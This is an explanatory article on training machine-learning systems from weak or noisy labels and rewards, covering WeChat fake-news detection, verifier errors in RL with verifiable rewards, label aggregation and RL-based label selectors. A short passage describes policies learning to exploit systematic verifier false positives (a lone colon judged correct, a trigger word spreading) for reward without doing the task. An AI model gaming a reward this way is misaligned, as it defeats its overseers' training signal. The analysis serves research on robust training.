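# Reinforcement learning from weak or noisy supervision signals

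## What are weak and noisy training signals?

Weak and noisy training signals are labels, scores and rewards that a machine-learning system learns from even though they are partly missing, vague, indirect or wrong. They are common because good signals are hard to get. Experts are few and slow, and for many tasks nobody can write down a complete test of success. In reinforcement learning, a machine-learning system tries out actions and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward. Engineers can use it to decide which doubtful labels another system should learn from, or to train a system directly on an unreliable reward.

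Reports of fake news on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social media app, are an example of a weak and noisy signal. Anyone who reads an article from one of the app's official accounts can report it as fake and add a short explanation. In *Weak Supervision for Fake News Detection via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019) used these reports to help train a fake-news detector. Checking articles by hand takes time and knowledge of the events, and the checked articles soon go out of date. Reports are free and arrive while an article is new. But some readers report true articles as fake, and some explanations are uninformative. The unchecked articles had about 1.4 reports each on average, so for many of them the only evidence was a single report.

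### Labels and what can be wrong with them

A label is the answer attached to a training example, here "fake" or "real". A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to predict the labels of new ones. Trusted labels are those checked by experts or some other reliable procedure, and there are usually few of them. Weak supervision means training on labels from cheaper, less exact sources, such as the readers' reports.

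Zhou's *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning* divides weak supervision into three kinds, with image labelling as the example. Supervision is incomplete when annotators have labelled only a few of the images, inexact when they have labelled each image as a whole but the task needs a label for every object in it, and inaccurate when they have chosen the wrong label, perhaps because they were careless or tired. *Weakly Supervised Learning for Facial Affective Behavior Analysis* (2021) adds indirect supervision, in which a label for something related to the target is used in place of a label for the target itself. All four kinds occur in the news case.

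| Defect | What is amiss | In the news case |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Most examples have no label | Experts have checked only a small share of the articles |
| Imprecise | The label covers more than the thing of interest | One verdict covers a whole article, though a single sentence is false |
| Indirect | The label records a stand-in for the target | A reader's suspicion stands in for falsity |
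| Wrong | The label contradicts the truth | A reader reports a true article |

The boundaries between these defects are loose. *From Weakly Supervised Learning to Biquality Learning* (Nodet, Lemaire and colleagues, 2020) treats them as axes, so a dataset can have several defects at once, each to a different degree. It classes labels produced by hand-written rules or by another model as inexact supervision, though such labels are often wrong as well. Rewards have the same defects. For instance, a single mark at the end of a long mathematical solution is imprecise because it doesn't show which step went wrong.

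### Policies, rewards and the two uses of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the learner gets rewards for its actions rather than correct answers to copy. It chooses those actions using a rule called a policy, which is usually a neural network. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat whose policy turns a heater on or off and which earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. The thermostat switches at random at first, but over many trials it comes to favour the actions that earned more reward. With a language model, the prompt takes the place of the room temperature, and the whole written answer usually counts as one action with one reward.

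The designer has a true reward in mind, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The learner receives only the observed reward, which may differ from the true one.

When reinforcement learning is used to filter noisy labels, the policy is a selector that keeps or discards weakly labelled examples one by one, and a classifier then trains on those it keeps. In the WeChat system, the selector's reward is the change in the detector's accuracy on a held-out set of labelled articles. The errors are in the weakly labelled examples, and the reward's reliability depends on the quality of the held-out labels.

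In reinforcement learning from a noisy reward, the policy is the system people want to use, such as a language model that solves mathematics problems. The errors are in the reward, and there may be no trusted labels to check it against.

### The policy-gradient update

Both kinds of policy can learn by the same method, the policy gradient. For a prompt x and an output y, one update has the form

Δθ = η · A · ∇θ log πθ(y | x)

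Here θ is the network's adjustable numbers, η is a small step size, and πθ(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to y. The gradient term, ∇θ log πθ(y | x), is the direction in which to change θ so that the output's log-probability rises fastest. A is the advantage, which is the output's reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward. The update pushes an output's log-probability up or down in proportion to its advantage. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average direction of learning, as Lambert explains, but it makes individual updates far less erratic.

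Much of the recent work on noisy rewards concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A language model answers a question, and a verifier, which is a program or another model, marks the answer as correct or incorrect. This mark is the reward. In mathematics, the verifier typically extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key; in programming, it runs the code against a set of tests. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI introduced the term with their Tülu 3 training recipe, and the Chinese company DeepSeek made the method popular with its R1 model. RLVR is attractive because the reward is cheap to produce and needs no human annotator. Many researchers also assumed that a model could hardly cheat the verifier.

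The usual algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier methods trained a second network, about as large as the policy, to supply the baseline. GRPO does without it. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

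Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

In this example, only answer A in a group of four is correct. If the verifier marks all four correctly, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The last two columns show what happens if the verifier wrongly accepts answer B.

| Answer | Truly correct? | Reward | Advantage | Reward with B accepted | Advantage with B accepted |
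|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.00 |
| B | No | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
| C | No | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
| D | No | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |

Because the advantages in a group always sum to zero, a mistake about one answer changes the credit given to all the others. The update now pushes B up as hard as A, and pushes A up less than it should. If the verifier had instead wrongly rejected A, all four rewards would be 0, so every advantage would be 0 and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. Practical code adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero in this case.

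### Measuring a verifier's errors

A verifier can make two kinds of mistakes. The false-positive rate, ρ+, is the share of incorrect outputs that it rewards. The false-negative rate, ρ−, is the share of correct outputs that it doesn't reward. These rates determine the entries of a two-by-two table called a confusion matrix, shown here with ρ+ = 0.2 and ρ− = 0.1.

| | Verifier gives reward 1 | Verifier gives reward 0 |
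|---|---|---|
| Output is correct | 1 − ρ− = 0.9 | ρ− = 0.1 |
| Output is incorrect | ρ+ = 0.2 | 1 − ρ+ = 0.8 |

Youden's index, written J, condenses the table into one number:

J = 1 − ρ+ − ρ− = 1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7

J is a correct output's chance of a reward (0.9) minus an incorrect output's chance (0.2), which here gives 0.7. A perfect verifier has J = 1. At J = 0, correct and incorrect outputs earn rewards equally often, so the verdicts carry no information. Below 0, incorrect outputs earn rewards more often than correct ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues argue in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) that under random errors the sign of J determines whether training improves the policy or ruins it.

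If the errors depend only on whether an output is correct, the average observed reward is ρ+ + J × (true reward). With ρ+ = 0.2 and J = 0.7, that is 0.2 for an incorrect output and 0.9 for a correct one. Because ρ+ is the same for every output, subtracting the group mean removes it and leaves the true signal shrunk by the factor J. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which rescales the signal again.

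J is more informative here than accuracy. On a hard problem where one answer in ten is correct, a verifier that rejects everything is right 90% of the time, but it has J = 0 and provides no training signal. The verifier in the table is right only 81% of the time but has J = 0.7. Out of 1,000 answers to this problem, it rewards 90 of the 100 correct ones and 180 of the 900 incorrect ones, so two-thirds of its rewards go to wrong answers. Learning can still work because each correct answer is much more likely to be rewarded than each incorrect one.

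Error rates vary widely among real verifiers. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model used as a verifier on the same set rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones, for a J of about 0.50.

### Random and systematic errors

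Two verifiers with the same confusion matrix can err in different ways. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls errors random if, given whether the output is correct, they don't depend on the question or the output. A verifier that reverses each verdict with probability 0.1 makes random errors. Systematic errors depend on some property of the question or the output. For example, a checker that compares answers character by character against the key "1/2" will always reject the equivalent answer "0.5".

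Nodet and colleagues distinguish three kinds of labeling error: those equally likely on every example, those whose probability differs between classes, and those whose probability also depends on the particular example. Only the third kind counts as systematic here. A verifier with ρ+ = 0.2 and ρ− = 0.1 errs twice as often on incorrect outputs as on correct ones, but its errors can still be purely random.

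Suppose one verifier rejects a tenth of all correct answers at random, while another rejects every correct answer written as a decimal, and a tenth of the correct answers are decimals. Both have a false-negative rate of ρ− = 0.1. The random rejections affect all styles of answer equally and largely average out over many updates. The decimal rejections consistently penalize one style, so the policy can learn to write fractions instead. That does little harm and even lowers the false-negative rate.

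The same process is more dangerous when false positives are systematic. Gupta and Joshi report that some language models used as judges have approved a response that was only a colon. A policy that discovers such a trick gets full reward without doing the task. A systematic false positive is an exploitable error if the policy can learn to trigger it at will.

### Why the learner can move towards the errors

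In ordinary supervised learning, the training set is fixed before training starts. If 5% of the labels are wrong, 5% stay wrong however long the classifier trains. The classifier may well learn a pattern in the errors, such as readers always reporting a certain newspaper, but it cannot add more such errors to its data. A selector also works from a fixed pool, although it can fill its selection with mislabelled examples.

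A policy that learns from a noisy reward generates its own training data, so the data change as the policy changes. An experiment in *DeepSeekMath* shows how much this can matter even without a faulty reward. It compared two versions of a small model trained on its own correct solutions, one using solutions sampled from the starting model and the other using fresh solutions from the current model. The two versions did about equally well early on, when the starting and current models still produced similar solutions. Later, the version trained on fresh solutions did clearly better on both benchmarks.

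A systematic error can grow in this loop. Suppose a verifier's only flaw is that it accepts any answer containing a certain word, and 1% of the policy's wrong answers contain it. Then ρ+ = 0.01 and J = 0.99, which looks excellent. But on a hard prompt where all four answers are wrong and one has the word, that answer gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as the only correct answer in the example above. The update makes the word more likely. Once half the wrong answers contain it, ρ+ is 0.5, even though the verifier hasn't changed. The error rate therefore depends on both the verifier and the policy, and a measurement taken before training can miss most of the errors that arise later.

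This drift has a limit. Rad and colleagues point out that RLVR cannot strengthen a correct solution that the policy never produces, and the same holds for a trick that exploits an error in the reward. An error that no output ever triggers therefore does no damage.

### Learning from human feedback

Many tasks have no answer key, so the reward has to come from people's judgements. Lambert describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two outputs, and use them to train a reward model that predicts how good an output is. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Errors can enter when a hurried or confused person picks the worse output, which is why the statistical model of how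 people choose matters. They can also enter when the reward model misjudges outputs unlike those people compared.

To keep the policy from drifting too far in pursuit of a high score, developers usually add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the starting model. The policy then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the price of moving. A large β holds the policy close to the starting model, and a small one leaves it freer to chase the reward, errors included. Lambert notes that many RLVR programs now switch the penalty off. A reward model gives a score on a continuous scale, so it has no false-positive rate until someone picks a pass mark. Its mistakes are easier to see in pairs of outputs that it ranks the wrong way round.

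## How are noisy labels cleaned without reinforcement learning?

Most methods for cleaning noisy labels don't use reinforcement learning. When several sources have labelled the same texts, engineers can combine the labels and give more weight to the more reliable sources. When each text has only one label, they can look for labels that a classifier fits poorly, or use a small set of trusted labels to judge the rest. Engineers increasingly use language models to label texts, which is cheap but introduces its own errors.

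### Estimating error rates without an answer key

When several people label the same articles and disagree, a majority vote counts careful and careless annotators equally. Weighting them by skill requires their error rates. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate these rates without the true labels. Dawid and Skene had patient records in mind, where nobody may ever learn the true answer.

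In their model, every item has one true label, and every annotator has a confusion matrix of the kind used for verifiers. Given the true label, the annotators make their mistakes independently of one another. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) points out that this is a naive Bayes model, a standard tool in statistics. The probability that an item's true label is k is then

P(k | votes) ∝ πₖ × C₁(k, vote 1) × C₂(k, vote 2) × …

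where πₖ is the share of items whose true label is k, and Cₘ(k, v) is the probability that annotator m answers v when the truth is k. Neither is known at the start, so the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm estimates them in rounds:

1. Guess the labels, typically by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and calculate each annotator's confusion matrix and the share of each label (the M-step).
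3. Use the formula above to recalculate the label probabilities of every item (the E-step).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For example, suppose one annotator read articles whose probabilities of being fake add up to 50, and the articles she called fake account for 40 of that total. The next M-step sets her estimated chance of recognising a fake article to 40/50, or 0.8.

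### A worked example

If there are two equally common labels and each source is equally accurate on both, the formula becomes a weighted vote. A source with accuracy a gets the weight log(a / (1 − a)), its log-odds of being right.

| Source | Accuracy | Weight | Vote on one article |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 2.20 | Fake |
| B | 0.7 | 0.85 | Real |
| C | 0.6 | 0.41 | Real |

A majority vote labels this article real, while the weighted vote labels it fake, by 2.20 to 1.25. The chance that A is right while B and C are wrong is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108, and the chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042. The article is therefore fake with probability 0.108 / 0.150 = 0.72. The weighted vote always matches A's label here, and B and C affect only the confidence in it. Over many articles, the weighted vote is therefore right 90% of the time, the same as A alone, compared with 83.4% for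 the majority vote.

The sources' accuracies can be estimated from the votes themselves. In this example, A and B agree on 66% of articles, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 54%. For a source with accuracy a, let s = 2a − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect source. If the errors are independent, doubling two sources' agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of their s values: 0.32 for A and B, 0.16 for A and C, and 0.08 for B and C. A's s squared is therefore 0.32 × 0.16 / 0.08 = 0.64, so its s is 0.8 and its accuracy is 0.9.

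The square root could also be −0.8, which would mean A is usually wrong, so the method has to assume the sources are mostly better than chance. It also needs at least three sources, because two sources have only one agreement rate. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the Dawid–Skene model to just two language-model classifiers and used 400 human labels to anchor the estimates.

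### Data programming and Snorkel

*Data Programming* (2016), by Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, extended the idea from human annotators to labelling functions, which are short programs that label some texts and abstain on the rest. In one biomedical task, a function looks for the word "causes" between the names of a chemical and a disease. It labels the pair as causal if the chemical comes first and as not causal if the disease comes first, and it abstains if the word is absent. Other functions might look the pair up in a database or run an older classifier.

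Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Snorkel*, turned this into a software system. Users write the functions, and Snorkel fits a label model, which estimates each function's accuracy from the agreements and conflicts and gives every text a probability for each label. A classifier then trains on these probabilities. For the article in the example, its training loss would be

0.72 × (loss if the label is fake) + 0.28 × (loss if the label is real)

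The classifier can correctly label examples that the rules used to train it don't cover. All 33 labelling functions abstained on a sentence about myasthenia gravis appearing after a patient received magnesium, but the trained network correctly classified the link as causal. On a range of text and image tasks, Snorkel came within an average of 3.6% of the performance of models trained on large hand-labelled datasets.

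Ratner, De Sa and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, more unlabelled text reduces the classifier's error at the same rate as more hand-labelled text would. Two of these conditions are that the label model describes the labelling functions correctly and that, once the functions' votes are known, the text's features carry no further information about the true label. Systematic errors violate the second condition. For example, if a rule fails mainly on sentences containing "not", that word still carries information about the true label after the rule has voted.

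Estimating each source's accuracy often gains little over a plain majority vote. In five Snorkel applications, it raised label accuracy by between 0.1 and 7.0 percentage points. When most texts have only one vote, there are few votes to weigh against each other, and when texts have many votes from decent sources, the majority is nearly always right. The gains come when the number of votes is between these extremes. *Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of combining votes on realistic text-classification tasks. Majority vote and Dawid–Skene did best, usually with Snorkel's label model close behind.

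### How correlated sources break the estimate

Suppose three more users write rules that duplicate source C. C and its three copies have a combined weight of 1.62, and adding B brings the total to 2.47, which exceeds A's 2.20. The copies add no new evidence, but they lower the probability that the article is fake from 0.72 to 0.43.

This calculation uses the true accuracies. Estimating them can make the problem far worse, because copies always agree and agreement raises a function's estimated accuracy. Ratner and colleagues give an extreme case with ten functions. Five are copies of one another and are right 50% of the time, while the other five are independent and right 99% of the time. The best-fitting independent model rates the copies as 100% accurate and the good functions as 50% accurate, because it uses the copies' shared vote as the truth and the good functions match that vote only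 half the time.

The remedy is to model the dependencies. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017) describes a way to find them from the votes alone, and Snorkel uses it. When Ratner and colleagues pooled 125 functions written by participants in a user study, many of them probably redundant, this approach reached an F1 score of 56.6, compared with 50.0 for the best individual participant's functions. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, here on a scale of 0 to 100.) Even so, *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models* (2021) reports that popular software and much of the research ignore dependencies because they are hard to specify correctly.

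### Distant supervision

Labels can also come from matching text to a database of known facts, a method called distant supervision. Mintz, Bills and colleagues used Freebase, a large public database, to train a classifier that extracts facts from Wikipedia (*Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, 2009). Freebase listed Richmond as a place in Virginia, so any sentence naming both became a training example for the relation "contains". That label is correct for "Richmond, the capital of Virginia". But Freebase also listed Nantes as a place in France, so a sentence about how the Edict of Nantes helped the Protestants of France got the same label, even though the sentence isn't about where Nantes is.

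To reduce the effect of such mistakes, Mintz and colleagues pooled the evidence from all sentences that mentioned the same pair, so that the other sentences could outweigh a misleading one. Their system could extract 10,000 facts, of which 67.6% were correct.

The typical error is a false positive, where a sentence mentions two things without stating the relation between them. Riedel, Yao and McCallum argue in *Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text* that this is worst when the database has little to do with the text. Much of Freebase came from Wikipedia, so Wikipedia's sentences often state Freebase's facts, while news articles tend to leave them out. *Manual Evaluation Matters* (2021) found that as many as 53% of the labels for pairs were wrong in NYT10, a popular dataset of news text labelled this way.

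The labels also include false negatives, because a pair missing from the database gets the label "no relation" even if the text states a relation. *Active Testing* (2020) found 35 such cases (8.75%) in a random sample of 400 pairs from the NYT10 test set.

The test labels came from the same matching process as the training labels, so a classifier could be marked correct for reproducing the errors. *Manual Evaluation Matters* used test sets labeled by people instead, and some conclusions changed. Pre-trained language models performed best overall, but they were more prone to false positives than earlier methods.

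### Small losses and co-teaching

If each text has only one label, engineers cannot check whether labels agree, but they can still find likely errors by using the order in which neural networks learn. Correctly labelled texts of the same kind change the network's weights in similar directions, while the changes from randomly mislabelled texts conflict and largely cancel out. The network therefore learns the common pattern first and memorises the exceptions later. Early in training, it tends to assign a wrong label a low probability, which gives that label a high loss.

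*Co-teaching* (2018) filters the data with two networks. In each small batch, each network picks the examples with the lowest loss and passes them to the other network to train on. A single network choosing its own examples would tend to reinforce its own mistakes, whereas two networks make partly different ones. The networks keep every example at first, then drop a growing share until it reaches the estimated share of wrong labels. With an estimated 20% wrong labels and batches of 100, each network eventually passes on 80 examples.

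*Training Object Detectors With Noisy Data* (2019) describes several requirements for the method. More than half the labels must be correct, or the errors may become the dominant pattern. Someone has to estimate the share of wrong labels in advance. If the networks start dropping examples too slowly, they memorise the errors first, and if they start too quickly, their losses don't yet indicate which labels are wrong.

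High loss is also an imperfect sign of a wrong label. Correctly labelled texts can have a high loss because they are unusual or belong to a rare class. The survey *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024) warns that selection mistakes can accumulate when examples are ambiguous. Systematic errors, in contrast, give wrong labels a low loss. If readers always report a certain newspaper, for example, a network quickly learns to classify that newspaper's articles as "fake".

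Experiments with BERT, a pre-trained language model that researchers often adapt to classify text, support this. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) found that existing methods for handling noise didn't always improve BERT's performance and sometimes reduced it. According to the summary of their results in *Handling Realistic Label Noise in BERT Text Classification* (2023), BERT could already withstand random errors if training stopped early enough. When the errors depended on the text, neither co-teaching nor the other methods tested raised its best performance.

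### Confident learning

Confident learning uses a classifier's predicted probabilities to look for wrong labels. Engineers split the data into parts and predict the labels in each part with a classifier trained only on the other parts, so that no prediction comes from a memorised label. They then set a threshold for each class, which is the average probability the classifier gives that class among examples labelled with it. If articles labelled "fake" have an average probability of 0.8 of being fake, an article labelled "real" with a 0.85 probability of being fake is above the threshold and is probably mislabelled.

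A separate threshold for each class accounts for the classifier's tendency to be more confident about some classes than others. Counting the suspicious cases for each pair of labels gives an estimated confusion matrix for the whole dataset. Engineers can then remove or recheck the most suspicious examples. They can also use estimated error rates to correct the training loss so that, on average, it equals the loss on true labels.

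The method assumes that label errors depend on the true class, not on the particular text, and that the classifier's probabilities are reasonably good. It fails on the newspaper example for much the same reason as co-teaching. The other parts of the data contain the same bias against the newspaper, so a classifier trained on them predicts the same wrong labels.

### Reweighting with trusted labels

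A trusted set can expose such a bias because its labels don't share it. In learned reweighting, each noisy example gets a weight that depends on whether training on it would also help on the trusted examples:

wᵢ ∝ max(0, gᵢ · g_trusted)

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on noisy example i, and g_trusted is the average gradient on the trusted set. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step on the noisy example also reduces the loss on the trusted set, so the example gets a positive weight. If they point in opposing directions, its weight is zero. The method recalculates the weights for every batch. A selector trained by reinforcement learning can also use trusted labels, but it learns to keep or discard whole examples.

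The trusted set has to resemble the data the classifier will be used on. It can correct the bias against the newspaper only if it includes some of the newspaper's true articles. If the set is very small, the method may favor examples that fit the set's quirks.

Training directly on the trusted labels may also be better. Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) found in *Weaker Than You Think* that many sophisticated weak-supervision methods succeeded because researchers tuned them with clean validation labels, and that training on those labels was much more efficient. On many standard datasets, 50 clean labels were enough to match or beat some of the weak-supervision methods.

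Zhang and colleagues replied that the standard datasets are too easy. They confirmed that fewer than 200 clean labels were enough to match weak supervision on four of six existing tasks. But it took more than 1,000 on a task that sorts bank customers' questions into 77 types, which is too many types for 50 labels to include an example of each. In their experiments, weak labels often helped most when a model trained on them first and then continued on the clean ones.

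### Language models as annotators

Language models can now follow the same written instructions as human annotators. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and three doctoral students classify texts from 14 political science studies. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On the seven tasks where people agreed more, the students' average agreement with one another was 0.61, and agreement between the students and each model except the oldest ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the students' average agreement was 0.28, and the same models' agreement with the students ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. Paid crowd workers agreed with the students less than the models did.

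The models also tended to disagree on the same texts as the students. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much apparent error comes from ambiguous texts or instructions. When they clarified the instructions for one task, agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The students had no training on the tasks, though, so a trained team might set a higher standard.

Combining models' votes doesn't necessarily work well, even when the models are as accurate as a person. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on four tasks. In MNLI and SNLI, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI they picked the better of two explanations, and in RewardBench the better of two answers to a prompt. The first three tasks had labels from 100 people per item, and Kohli took the majority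 label as correct. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of nine models | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Best single model | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Expected vote if errors were independent | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

The votes fall short because the models tend to be wrong on the same items. The number of independent votes that a panel of k voters is worth is approximately

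k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. On MNLI φ was 0.391, so nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. However many similar models one adds, the number can't exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many items that divide people, but ambiguity can't explain them all. On MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem in multiple-choice legal questions, which have an answer key. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best of them scored 90.5% alone.

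Choosing models from different developers makes their errors only a little less correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among models from the same developer, but also among more accurate models. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of models from different developers.

Chen (2026) points out a limit of voting in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, which is that no method that picks one of the models' answers can be right when all of them are wrong. All nine of Kohli's models were wrong on 5.1% of the MNLI items, so no weighting scheme could have scored above 94.9%. Chen tested 67 models on mathematics, science and code, and found that combining them rarely beat the best single model.

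Aggregation is still useful when there are no trusted labels for identifying the best model, because a majority vote is safer than picking a model at random. Kohli's nine models averaged 67.5% on MNLI, and their majority vote scored 4.5 points higher. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) recommends a plain majority vote over Dawid–Skene for panels of 10 to 20 fairly good models. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) favors Dawid–Skene when annotators have different patterns of error, but language models often have similar ones.

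People can also use disagreement between models to choose which texts to review, as Nakamura and colleagues suggest. On MNLI, the majority vote was right on 90.9% of the items where all nine models agreed and on 63.1% of the rest. Reviewing the rest would therefore catch most of the errors, but it would miss the 29 items on which all nine models gave the same wrong answer.

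## How can reinforcement learning choose which labels to trust?

Reinforcement learning can treat choosing which labels to trust as a series of decisions. A selector keeps or discards each weakly labelled example, and its reward depends on how useful the kept examples are to the classifier. Nobody has to mark which labels are wrong, because the reward measures the quality of the selection as a whole.

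Keeping or discarding an example is an all-or-nothing choice, so ordinary gradient descent can't pass the classifier's error back to the selector. The policy gradient avoids this problem because it needs only the probability of each decision and the final reward.

### Selectors for relation extraction

Two early selectors were designed to clean text labelled by distant supervision, which labels sentences by matching them to a database. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Relation Classification from Noisy Data*, put all the sentences about one pair of entities into a bag. They inspected 100 bags and found that 53 had no sentence stating the labelled relation. A method that always keeps the best sentence in each bag would therefore keep many errors.

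A selector's state is the information it has when it makes a decision. Here the state consists of a vector for the current sentence, the average vector of the sentences already kept, and vectors for the two things named. At the end of the bag, the selector receives

reward = average of log p(label | sentence) over the kept sentences

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the bag's label. If the selector keeps nothing, it receives the average for the whole training set, so it gains by dropping a bag whose sentences all fit worse than that.

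This reward needs no trusted labels, but it is the classifier's average loss with the sign reversed. It therefore relies on low loss to identify correct labels, as small-loss selection does, and has the same weakness: a wrong label gets a high reward if the classifier has learned to predict it.

Feng and colleagues checked 300 of the selector's decisions by hand.

| | Label correct | Label wrong |
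|---|---|---|
| Kept | 45 | 19 |
| Discarded | 59 | 177 |

The selector's decisions to keep or discard sentences were right 74% of the time, but discarding every sentence would have been right 65% of the time. The share of correct labels is a better measure of its value, and this rose from 35% in the whole sample to 70% among the labels it kept. But the selector also discarded more than half of the correctly labelled sentences. On another 300 hand-labelled sentences, selection raised the classifier's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.64, or about 12 more sentences classified correctly, which could easily be chance.

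Qin, Xu and Wang (2018), in *Robust Distant Supervision Relation Extraction via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, based the reward on the classifier's performance instead. They trained a separate selector for each of ten relations. Its state combines the current sentence with the average of the sentences already removed, and the removed sentences become examples of "no relation". After each pass through the data, or epoch, a new classifier trains on the result, and the selector receives

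reward = 100 × (F1 in this epoch − F1 in the previous epoch)

The validation labels came from the same matching process as the training labels. The selector also filtered the validation set, so F1 could rise just because the selector had removed difficult sentences. A cap on removals limits this effect.

The average F1 over the ten relations was 82.7 on the original data, 83.8 when the selector had only its initial supervised training, and 85.4 after reinforcement learning. The labels used for scoring still came from the database, so these scores don't show how many of the removed labels were wrong.

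### How WeFEND works

WeFEND, the WeChat system introduced earlier, measures performance on articles that experts have labelled. Wang and colleagues decided against a reward based on the classifier's own probabilities because the news changes over time. The system has three neural networks: an annotator that labels articles from readers' reports, a selector, and a detector that classifies articles from their own text. It works as follows:

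1. **Annotation.** The annotator turns each report about an article into a vector, averages the vectors and outputs the probability that the article is fake. It learns from reports about expert-labelled articles and then gives every unlabelled article a weak label.
2. **State.** For each article, the selector receives the annotator's probability, the detector's probability, the article's greatest similarity to any article already kept, and the weak label. It also receives the averages of these four values over the articles kept so far.
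3. **Action.** The selector outputs a probability of keeping the article, and a random draw with that probability settles the decision.
4. **Reward.** After a bag of 100 articles, the detector retrains on those that the selector kept. The reward is R = new validation accuracy − baseline accuracy.
5. **Update.** The selector's weights θ change by the REINFORCE rule, a simple form of the policy gradient: θ ← θ + α · R · Σ ∇ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ). Here α is the step size, and the sum covers every decision aᵢ made in state sᵢ.
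6. **Target network.** A slowly changing copy of the selector, with weights θ′, makes the decisions for half of the bags. After each bag, θ′ ← 0.999 θ′ + 0.001 θ. If θ jumped to new values and stayed there, the copy would cover only 18% of the distance in 200 bags, so a few misleading rewards barely affect it.
7. **Detector training.** After 200 bags, the selector filters 200 newly drawn ones. The detector then trains on the sum of two losses with equal weight, one for the expert-labelled articles and one for the weakly labelled articles that remain.

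Steps 2 to 7 repeat in every epoch. The probabilities in the state indicate how reliable a label is, the similarity helps the selector avoid near-duplicates, and the weak label helps it balance fake and real articles. The selector never gets the text, so it can only learn general rules, such as keeping articles that the annotator labels with high confidence.

### Why good and bad decisions get the same credit

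Suppose a bag contains four articles, the validation set contains 488, and the retrained detector gets three more of the validation articles right, so R is about 0.006. The selector computes an unrestricted score for each article, which is then converted into a probability p of keeping it. The gradient of the log-probability of the selector's choice with respect to this score is 1 − p if it keeps the article and −p if it discards it.

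| Article | Weak label | Chance of keeping | Decision | Gradient | Gradient × R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | 0.6 | Keep | +0.4 | +0.0024 |
| B | Correct | 0.5 | Discard | −0.5 | −0.0030 |
| C | Wrong | 0.7 | Keep | +0.3 | +0.0018 |
| D | Wrong | 0.4 | Discard | −0.4 | −0.0024 |

The same R multiplies every gradient, so the update makes all four decisions more likely, including the mistakes of discarding B and keeping C. If accuracy had fallen by three articles instead, the update would have made all four less likely, including the good decisions about A and D.

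Good decisions coincide with higher rewards more often than bad ones do, but it takes many bags to detect the difference. Suppose each article in a bag of 100 raises or lowers accuracy by the same small amount, and the selector keeps each with probability one half. Variation from the other 99 decisions obscures the effect of any single one. An article must appear in about 100 bags before its effect is as large as the typical error in estimating it. WeFEND can learn faster because it learns about types of article, and each bag has many articles of the same type.

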